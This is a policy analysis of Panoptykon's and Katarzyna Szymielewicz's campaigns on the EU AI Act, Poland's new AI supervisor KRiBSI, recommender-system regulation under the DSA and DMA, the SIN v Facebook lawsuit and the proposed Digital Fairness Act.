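The coalition wanted to ban all predictive and profiling systems in policing and criminal justice, including those that rank neighbourhoods. Article 5 generally does not cover systems that score places, and it bans predicting that a particular person will commit a crime only if the prediction is based *solely* on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime. The word "solely" creates the same gap that Panoptykon closed in Polish banking law.

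The coalition again asked for a complete ban, this time on emotion recognition. The final ban covers only systems that read biometric data, such as a face or voice, in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. An employer, for example, may not use a camera to judge whether call-centre staff are cheerful. The act lists polygraphs and similar tools in migration control as high-risk rather than banned, so border guards may use them. iBorderCtrl, the EU-funded lie detector, would fall into that category today.

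### What an affected person can demand

Most of the other safeguards depend on whether a system counts as high-risk. The Commission's draft automatically classified every system intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, benefits or policing, as high-risk. Parliament and the Council each added an exception, and in September 2023 Panoptykon helped draft a separate coalition statement opposing these exceptions. *EU Trilogues* had already warned that developers would put their own systems in too low a risk category.

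The final Article 6 lets a provider declare a listed system low-risk if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares a human decision. The provider must document its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, which removes much of the danger, since most scoring of applicants or claimants involves profiling. The provider still makes the first judgement about whether a system is low-risk.

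| | The coalition's demand | The final act |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Every deployer of a high-risk system, with publication and the involvement of affected people | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance (Article 27) |
| Public register | Every deployment of a high-risk system | Providers' systems and public bodies' uses; police, migration and border entries go into a closed section (Article 49) |
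| Complaints | Individuals and public interest groups, with an investigation and effective remedies | Anyone may complain to the supervisory authority, which takes the complaint into account (Article 85) |
| Explanation | Any decision made with the help of a system under the act | Decisions with significant adverse effects that rely on most Annex III systems (Article 86) |

If a private company rejects a job applicant after software has ranked her CV, the company must tell her that it uses such a system and, if she asks, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This improves on the 2021 proposal, but the company still doesn't have to assess the effect on her rights or register its use of the software. She or an organisation like Panoptykon can complain to a regulator, though the act doesn't entitle her to a decision on the complaint. Under the GDPR, she could take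 a regulator to court for ignoring her complaint.

An unemployed person dealing with a public job centre has more protection on paper, because public bodies must carry out the assessment and register. But the act would probably not cover the formula Poland used to score unemployed people until 2019. That formula was a points table, and the recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people.

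### Szymielewicz's verdict

In *No change has happened, absolutely none*, a 2024 interview with Henning for the German site netzpolitik.org, Szymielewicz called the EU's laws aimed at big technology companies "all really good" but worried about how they would work in practice. Companies had responded to the GDPR with irritating practices that turned people against it. She believed this was deliberate, though she offered no evidence of intent, and she feared the same would happen with the AI Act.

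She was harsher about the exemptions. In her experience, the Council brings them to every trilogue, and they are "always, always, always about national security". Her example was the Polish border. Panoptykon was collecting cases of surveillance by the Polish administration and could get almost no information. "There is a fence and that fence has cameras," she said, but she did not know how the authorities used drones, or whether they gathered biometric data or profiled migrants. She had hoped the act's public databases would show this, but the late exemptions made her less sure. Her doubt was justified, because the final text closes border authorities' entries to the public and requires no entry for systems used only for national security.

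She thought a European definition of national security, which some in Brussels favoured, was worth trying but unlikely to help unless someone inside each country could investigate. She wanted an independent Polish office, staffed by people such as retired judges and former secret service officials, to hear citizens' complaints about the services. She accepted that spyware such as Pegasus, which can take over a phone, might be lawful with proper safeguards, a less absolute position than the coalition's on facial recognition.

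Asked where European policy was heading, Szymielewicz said that as a lobbyist she thought civil society was "doing great", but as a citizen she felt that "the Titanic is going down", because the laws repair parts of an economy built on surveillance without changing its logic.

The coalition devoted little of its demands to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. *EU Trilogues* asked for clear duties on their providers, so that smaller firms building on a model would not carry burdens better suited to its developer. It presented this as a matter of fairness along the supply chain and did not mention catastrophic risk. The final act goes well beyond this by requiring developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, to assess and reduce dangers. According to the recitals, these include help with weapons and loss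 of human control.

### The AI Omnibus

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which Parliament and the Council agreed on in 2026. The rules will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

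Industry had campaigned for this. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Their best argument was that the technical standards on how providers could comply were late. A firm that built its testing and documentation without them might have to redo the work, and small firms could least afford that.

This is a good reason to delay requirements on data quality or accuracy, but not impact assessments, which a public body can carry out without an engineering standard. The postponement covers those assessments too. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so the rejected job applicant will probably have to wait until December 2027 to use it.

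The Commission also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they had declared low-risk under Article 6, calling it needless paperwork. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement. Without it, outsiders would have had no list of the companies that had exempted themselves. The lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

### Poland's supervisor

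National authorities do most of the enforcement, and Poland was nearly a year late in creating one. Its act on AI systems, *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026), sets up a Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI). The commission has a chair, two deputies and four members chosen by the regulators for competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms. The data protection authority and the Ombudsman have no vote. The chair must have a record in AI and at least three years of management experience in computing, but does not need a background in human rights.

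The Sejm, the lower house, appoints KRiBSI's chair for five years with the Senate's consent and can dismiss her only on listed grounds, which protects her from the government of the day. Her staff are less independent, since KRiBSI's inspectors are employees of the digital ministry. If the chair dies or loses office, the minister also picks the deputy who takes over. For AI in policing and border control, the EU act requires a supervisor as independent as a data protection authority, and it is debatable whether KRiBSI qualifies.

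Anyone, including a foundation, can complain to KRiBSI. The complaint must identify the system, set out the facts and say why they breach the law. If KRiBSI finds a possible breach, it opens proceedings, which may last up to six months and can end in fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice. Only the organisation under investigation is a party to the proceedings. The Polish act gives the complainant no right of appeal and sets no deadline for examining the complaint. Panoptykon and its allies had asked in 2023 for standalone complaints by public interest groups and for effective remedies, but Polish law provides only the first.

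Companies get much firmer guarantees, which address their usual objection that they cannot tell what the AI Act requires. A company can pay 150 złoty to ask KRiBSI whether its plans are lawful. KRiBSI must reply within 30 days, or 60 in complicated cases, and if it misses the deadline, the company's own interpretation stands. Inspections are remote by default, with seven days' notice.

A firm that stops a breach and discloses the facts can also settle for a fine 20 to 70% lower, or up to 90% lower if it reported itself. The Polish act rules out settlements after a death, serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property or the environment. It allows them after a violation of fundamental rights, even though the EU act also counts that as a serious incident.

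The Polish exemptions follow the EU ones and cover defence, national security (including the secret services) and most research. The prime minister, or the minister who coordinates the secret services, checks how the services use AI. Szymielewicz had asked instead for an independent office outside the chain of command. The Internal Security Agency must, however, add a section on AI to its activity report. The Border Guard is not one of the exempt services, so KRiBSI could in principle examine the cameras on the fence, unless the government classed them as a national security matter.

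### The first months

On 10 September 2026, Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog's *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026) announced that 22 civil society organisations had asked parliament to publish the list of candidates for chair and question them in public. Panoptykon probably wrote the letter, since the file bears its name. A day later, Łozińska (2026), in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*, reported that a hearing would take place and that the only candidate was Pamela Krzypkowska, a deputy director at the digital ministry. It is unclear whether the letter prompted the hearing.

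Civil society groups at the hearing asked Krzypkowska about the regulator's independence, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). Her career gave them reason to ask. Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) reports that she had run the ministry's work on a national language model, co-written the state's AI policy and earlier worked for Microsoft. She named legal certainty, support for innovators, education and co-operation as her four pillars, and spoke of balancing innovation against the protection of citizens. The Sejm appointed her on 18 September by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions.

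Her first planned inspections are closer to the coalition's concerns than her pillars are. They cover systems that assess emotions at work, which Article 5 bans, and apps that "undress" people in photographs. She also wants to check whether deepfakes are labelled, which has been mandatory since August.

Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026) reported that complaints were already arriving by the end of September, about a month before the act's complaints chapter took effect. In the same interview, Krzypkowska said that people stand behind AI's black boxes and cannot shift responsibility onto the technology, which is close to the thesis of "Black-Boxed Politics". She also dismissed talk of AI agents taking control as anthropomorphism, because people write the agents. That dismissal is too quick, since people don't choose each step an agent takes.

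By early November the Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji (KRiBSI) had announced on its website its first meeting, online services and recruitment for an advisory council of 9 to 15 unpaid members. Human rights foundations may nominate candidates, and KRiBSI chooses the members. The council's opinions don't bind KRiBSI, but the act lists a request from the council as a ground for opening proceedings. A seat on the council would give an organisation like Panoptykon more influence over a case than a complaint does.

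## Recommender systems and the power of large platforms

The AI Act's ban on manipulation would probably not cover Joanna's feed, and Szymielewicz has worked on social media mainly through the EU's laws on platforms. She targets recommender systems, the algorithms that select and order what users see. She objects to engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, react or keep watching, but she doesn't object to sorting itself. In *Grantee Spotlight*, she writes that people would be "entirely lost" online without sorting. In 2022 she came up with the Recommender Systems Task Force, an informal group of researchers and campaigners who study these systems and lobby the European Commission together.

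### How the goal changes the order

For each post it might show, the software estimates how likely the user is to take various actions. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest score first. Suppose Joanna could see two posts about back pain. Post A is about a 29-year-old whose back pain turned out to be a symptom of lung cancer, and post B is a clinic's guide to when back pain needs a doctor. The numbers below are invented.

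| Predicted action | Post A | Post B | Weight if the goal is engagement | Weight if the goal is her stated wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 20% | 12% | 1 | 0 |
| Comments | 5% | 1% | 10 | 0 |
| Presses "show me more" | 5% | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| Presses "show me less" | 30% | 5% | 0 | −1 |

With the engagement weights, post A scores 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 and post B scores 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22, so the cancer story comes first. With the other weights, the same posts and predictions give A a score of −0.25 and B a score of 0.15, so the guide comes first.

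Real platforms mix the two goals. When Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, but a predicted request to see less of something carried a heavy penalty.

### From ranking to harm

In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, a pair of essays for the DSA Observatory in 2026, Szymielewicz argues that engagement-based ranking spreads sensational and angry posts because they keep people clicking. Extremists and hostile governments learn to write such posts, and the platform shows them to millions of people. In her view, this divides the public further and makes elections easier to manipulate.

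Good evidence links engagement to anger. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one in 2023. About 62% of the political posts in the ranked feed expressed anger, versus 52% in the chronological feed. Users liked the ranked feed slightly better overall, but they did not prefer its political posts.

It is harder to show that ranking changes what people believe. In experiments during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed for three months and removed reshared posts for others. Neither change detectably altered political attitudes. Stanford Law School's *MC Weekly Update 7/31* lists the papers on these experiments and a third paper, whose title describes like-minded sources on Facebook as "prevalent but not polarizing". But Facebook was running emergency measures against inflammatory content around that election,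 63 of them by Szymielewicz's count. Bagchi and colleagues later objected in *Science* that the experiments had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the ranked one.

Later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues found that moving hostile partisan posts down people's feeds for ten days made those people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching users from a chronological to a ranked feed moved some of their opinions to the right, while switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect. Ranking can evidently shift attitudes, though the measured shifts are modest and differ between platforms. Szymielewicz claimed much more before the 2024 European elections, when she said in People vs Big Tech's *Momentum Grows to Tackle Toxic Social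 Media Algorithms* (2024), "It's simple: engagement = clickbait = disinfo."

Her main example has a similar weakness. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, analysts counted some 200,000 mentions spreading the Russian version overnight. That figure measures how much people and bots posted, but not how many of those posts reached readers because of the ranking.

She was more careful in an earlier briefing, People vs Big Tech's *Fixing Recommender Systems* (2023), which she drafted with her Panoptykon colleague Dorota Głowacka. It offers six hypotheses about how ranking may cause harm and acknowledges that researchers lacked the data to separate the effects of design from those of ordinary human behaviour.

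### A second test of Joanna's feed

Panoptykon's first study with Piotr Sapiezynski examined advertisements. The follow-up, *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023) ("Worried about your health?"), covers the posts Facebook labels "suggested for you". In June and July 2023, more than 2,500 of them appeared in the feed of a user with health anxiety, whom Panoptykon again calls Joanna. About 56% of these posts (1,416, or 27 a day) dealt with subjects she had described as toxic, mainly illness and death.

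For a week she pressed "I don't want to see this" on every post about death or disease. Then she stopped and waited, but saw no improvement. Sometimes Facebook showed her a dozen or more posts in a week about the same accident or murder.

According to Sapiezynski, her history still resembled that of people who engage with such stories, and Facebook's algorithm treats engagement as a sign that a user wants more. Panoptykon adds that pressing the button is also a form of engagement. This is plausible, but nobody outside Facebook could check how much weight the algorithm gave the button.

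As in the first study, the figures come from one woman who had complained, so they are weak evidence about other users. The button's failure matters more because Facebook offers the button to everyone. Mozilla had similarly found in 2022 that YouTube's "not interested" button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations. Szymielewicz said that the law didn't require Facebook to offer such a control, but that any control it offered should work.

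### "Safe by Default"

*Safe by Default* (2024), a People vs Big Tech paper that Szymielewicz drafted with input from four other experts, lists as its first demand that platforms turn profiling off by default. The feed would use only signals that people give deliberately, such as interests they declare and "show me more" or "show me less". It would no longer take into account that Joanna lingered over a story about cancer at night. Users could also move sliders, for example towards local news, reset the feed, or press a "hard stop" button to remove a subject completely.

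Most people seldom press buttons to say what they want to see, so a feed based only on stated preferences may have very little information about a user, who may find it dull. Szymielewicz cites the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, which suggests that ranking for users' long-term interests could keep them on a platform longer. She doubts that companies will try it without pressure.

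A second demand is to rank by something other than engagement. One method is bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of left-wing readers and 5% of right-wing readers approve of one post, while 40% of each group approve of another. The first post has the higher average approval, 47.5% against 40%. If the algorithm multiplies the two rates instead, the second post ranks higher, with a score of 0.16 against 0.045.

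Bridging requires a platform to work out from people's past reactions who usually disagrees with whom. That is hard to reconcile with turning profiling off, even if the result is the same for every reader. Bridging can also push an accurate report down the feed because it embarrasses one side. Szymielewicz accepts that bridging is not a simple fix. She says the same of moving credible news outlets up the feed, since someone must decide which outlets are credible.

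The briefing also asks for prompts that make people think before they share, and for an end to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications switched on by default and buttons that don't work as described. It warns that changes to a recommender system can cause new harms and asks for tests before they are made.

### Why a chronological feed is not enough

Since 2023 the DSA has required the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. They have mostly responded with a chronological feed or a list of popular posts. Szymielewicz finds both poor, because a chronological feed puts a close friend's news below whatever a busy account posted a minute ago, and a "trending" feed still rewards sensational posts, without tailoring them to the reader. Platforms also make these feeds hard to find and don't set them as the default. Users try them and switch back, so the companies can say that people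 prefer engagement-based ranking.

The Meta experiments partly support Szymielewicz. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw less uncivil content. The results also count against the 2024 campaign. Tanya O'Carroll, who led People vs Big Tech, called a switch to non-profiled feeds an "immediate fix" that platforms could make within 14 weeks, but the feeds they had ready were largely the kind Szymielewicz later called inadequate.

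She wants the Commission to use several of the DSA's articles together:

| Article | What the DSA requires | What Szymielewicz wants from it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | No interfaces that deceive or manipulate users | Action against ranking that exploits impulse and gives users no real way to state their wishes | Leaves out practices that consumer or data protection law covers |
| 27 | Platforms explain their main ranking criteria and make any choice of feed easy to reach | A choice that includes feeds run by outside companies | Its wording deals with options the platform itself offers |
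| 34 and 35 | The largest platforms assess systemic risks and reduce them, including by changing their ranking | Safer defaults, and guidance that recommends outside feeds | The platform writes the assessment and chooses the measures first |
| 38 | The largest platforms offer a feed without profiling | A usable alternative | The feed need not be good, or the default |

Her reading of Article 25 rests on the Knight-Georgetown Institute's comparison with a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps. The host refills it, although the guest had meant to eat less. The comparison is a good argument against treating every click as a preference. The legal argument is less certain, because Article 25 concerns the design of interfaces, and a company can argue that a ranking formula isn't part of that design.

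Article 35 of the Digital Services Act, which covers how platforms must reduce the risks they identify under Article 34, names recommender systems. But according to Szymielewicz, the platforms' first risk assessments reused old material and focused on removing content, with little about design.

### Letting other companies run the feed

Szymielewicz doubts that regulators can make companies redesign feeds they profit from. During the DSA negotiations in 2021, Panoptykon fought for an amendment that would have forced the largest platforms to allow third-party recommender systems. The amendment failed, but she still supports the idea. Reviglio (2025), in *Making Media Pluralism Work in the Age of Algorithms*, traces it to the "middleware" that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed in 2021.

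The technical term is interoperability, which means that independent services can connect to a platform and work with it. Joanna would keep her Facebook account and friends but choose, say, a newspaper or a patients' charity to order her feed. Facebook would give that provider access to the posts and connections it needs, and the provider would send back a ranking. People vs Big Tech's *Algorithmic plurality*, to which Panoptykon contributed, points out that the social network Bluesky already offers such a choice.

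In the second part of *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, published on 23 February 2026, she sets out three steps:

1. *The Digital Markets Act.* Article 7 already obliges dominant messaging services to connect with smaller ones. The Commission has to consider in its review of the law whether to extend this to social networks. Szymielewicz also wants users to be able to replace a platform's ranking algorithm.
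2. *The Digital Fairness Act*, a consumer law that the Commission was then preparing. She wanted it to let people reach a platform through an app of their choice, and to give them a right to "fair optimisation", meaning ranking that serves the user's own aims.
3. *The DSA.* The Commission would first enforce the existing rules on choosing a feed, then read Article 27 as covering outside providers. If that fails, lawmakers could rewrite the article in the revision planned for 2027.

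She cites third-party apps for Reddit and Twitter as proof that the second step is easy. These apps worked, but they depended on the companies' permission. Twitter shut them out in 2023, and Reddit raised its charges so much that several closed.

Privacy is a serious problem for the plan. Joanna can consent for herself, but her feed is mostly other people's posts, including some meant only for friends. Facebook once let outside apps collect data about users' friends, and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million people through one of those apps. A provider could avoid most of this danger by ranking only public posts, but Joanna's feed would be worse.

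Every outside connection also gives spammers and data thieves another way in. The providers therefore have to be vetted, but a platform that does the vetting itself can reject rivals in the name of security. Article 7 allows only safeguards that are strictly necessary and proportionate. This rule is sensible but likely to lead to litigation.

A provider would also have to cover the cost of sorting thousands of posts for each user almost instantly, and the economist Avinash Collis's findings suggest that few users would pay for this. A provider that relied on advertising would soon have its own reasons to maximise engagement, so the public-interest feeds Szymielewicz hopes for would probably need public money or donations.

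Some users would choose divisive feeds. When Milli and colleagues reordered posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but people who wanted posts they agreed with saw more of them. A partisan broadcaster could lawfully run a popular feed on Facebook. The plan's advantage is that a propagandist would have to manipulate many algorithms instead of one. Szymielewicz answers that nobody will know which approach works "unless somebody tries", but this supports a trial with public posts better than it supports opening everything at once.

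### SIN v Facebook

The most drastic power a platform has over speakers is to remove them. Społeczna Inicjatywa Narkopolityki (SIN), a Polish group founded in 2011, advises drug users on how to reduce the dangers. In 2018 Facebook deleted SIN's page, which had 16,000 followers, and its Facebook groups for violating "Community Standards". In January 2019 the company also removed a SIN account on Instagram. Panoptykon's *SIN vs Facebook case* reports that SIN never learned which posts broke which rules and that its appeals to the company failed.

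SIN sued Facebook in May 2019 with Panoptykon's support. It relied on Articles 23 and 24 of the Polish Civil Code, which protect "personal rights". Organisations have these rights as well as people. SIN claimed that Facebook had violated its freedom of speech and harmed its reputation by implying that its work was harmful. The following month, a Warsaw court ordered Facebook to preserve the deleted material and leave SIN's new pages alone during the case.

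The case then moved slowly. Facebook refused the court papers because nobody on its Irish litigation team spoke Polish, although it served about 20 million Poles in their own language. SIN had to pay 8,841.56 złoty for a translation, and donors covered the bill within five days. The first hearing took place in February 2023.

On 13 March 2024 the court ordered Meta (formerly Facebook) to restore the pages and apologise. SIN's lawyers at Wardyński & Partners write in *Civil Society Drug Policy Initiative (SIN) v Meta* that the judges found Meta had violated SIN's freedom of expression and reputation by removing the pages without giving reasons or a real chance to appeal.

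Meta appealed, arguing mainly that its terms of service required the case to be heard in Ireland. The court had already rejected this argument. As EDRi's *Six years in court fighting against arbitrary censorship* (2025) explains, the clause on Irish jurisdiction was introduced after the removals, EU law lets victims sue where the harm occurred, and the clause was unfair to users. In May 2025 the pages were still offline and the appeal was pending, so the 2024 judgment was not yet final.

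Panoptykon's *SIN wins against Facebook* (2024) concludes that platforms cannot decide at their own discretion who may say what online. The judgment is narrower than that, because it faults Meta for giving no reasons and no effective appeal, and a company that provided both could still ban advice on drugs. Meta has an understandable interest in removing posts that encourage teenagers to take drugs, even if SIN's posts did the opposite. The case also shows how little a court can do for ordinary users, who would rarely have free lawyers and six years to spend on a lawsuit.

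Ranking gives platforms a less visible form of the same power. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined a fall in users' reactions to news and checked whether publishers were posting less or users had become less active in general. A publisher that loses readers through ranking has no page deletion to challenge in court. If platforms moved "credible" sources up the feed, as "Safe by Default" proposes, a group like SIN would also need a way to contest a low rating.

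### Enforcement and new law by December 2026

The DSA gives users like SIN a cheaper route than a lawsuit, through a national authority and certified dispute bodies. Poland has been slow to provide it. President Karol Nawrocki vetoed the implementing law in January 2026, calling the law's powers over content a form of censorship, and in June deputy minister Standerski (2026) told parliament that his ministry was still working on an amendment. Poland's consumer authority, UOKiK, has used other powers. Its *No such number* (2026) announced charges against Meta for possibly failing to give users an effective way to contact the company.

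The Commission has become bolder on feeds since Szymielewicz called its enforcement cautious. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok's design, including infinite scroll, breached the DSA by pushing people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings on autoplay and infinite scroll at Facebook and Instagram, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU*. In early November it criticised TikTok's recommender system itself, which comes closer to her main complaint. Preliminary findings don't oblige a company to change anything, and Meta and TikTok can contest a final decision in court.

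The DMA's duty to interoperate still covers messaging and calls but not social networks. Companies also dispute which services the law covers. In June 2026, the EU's General Court upheld the designation of Meta's Messenger but annulled that of Marketplace, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Akt o rynkach cyfrowych* (2026).

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would extend the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader and close the gap in Article 25, as Szymielewicz had hoped. The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements. Continuing to use a service would also count as a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony,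 Esposito and colleagues, 2026). That would help someone like Joanna, since it is doubtful that watching one more video counts as a decision under the AI Act.

Adults would get the right to switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, while a separate proposal, the KIDS Act, would ban them for children. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, calls the category made up, because social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and no clinical evidence shows that these features cause one. That is a fair objection to the word "addictive", but consumer law does not need a medical diagnosis to restrict a design that works against users' wishes.

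Campaigners object that the features would stay on until someone turns them off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for EDRi in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that this leaves the work to users. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, replied that many adults like some of these features, such as the "streaks" that count consecutive days of exercise or language practice. Her argument is more convincing for a language app than for infinite scroll, and lawmakers could set different defaults for the two. An off switch would also give users far less control than a right to bring in another provider's feed. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force.
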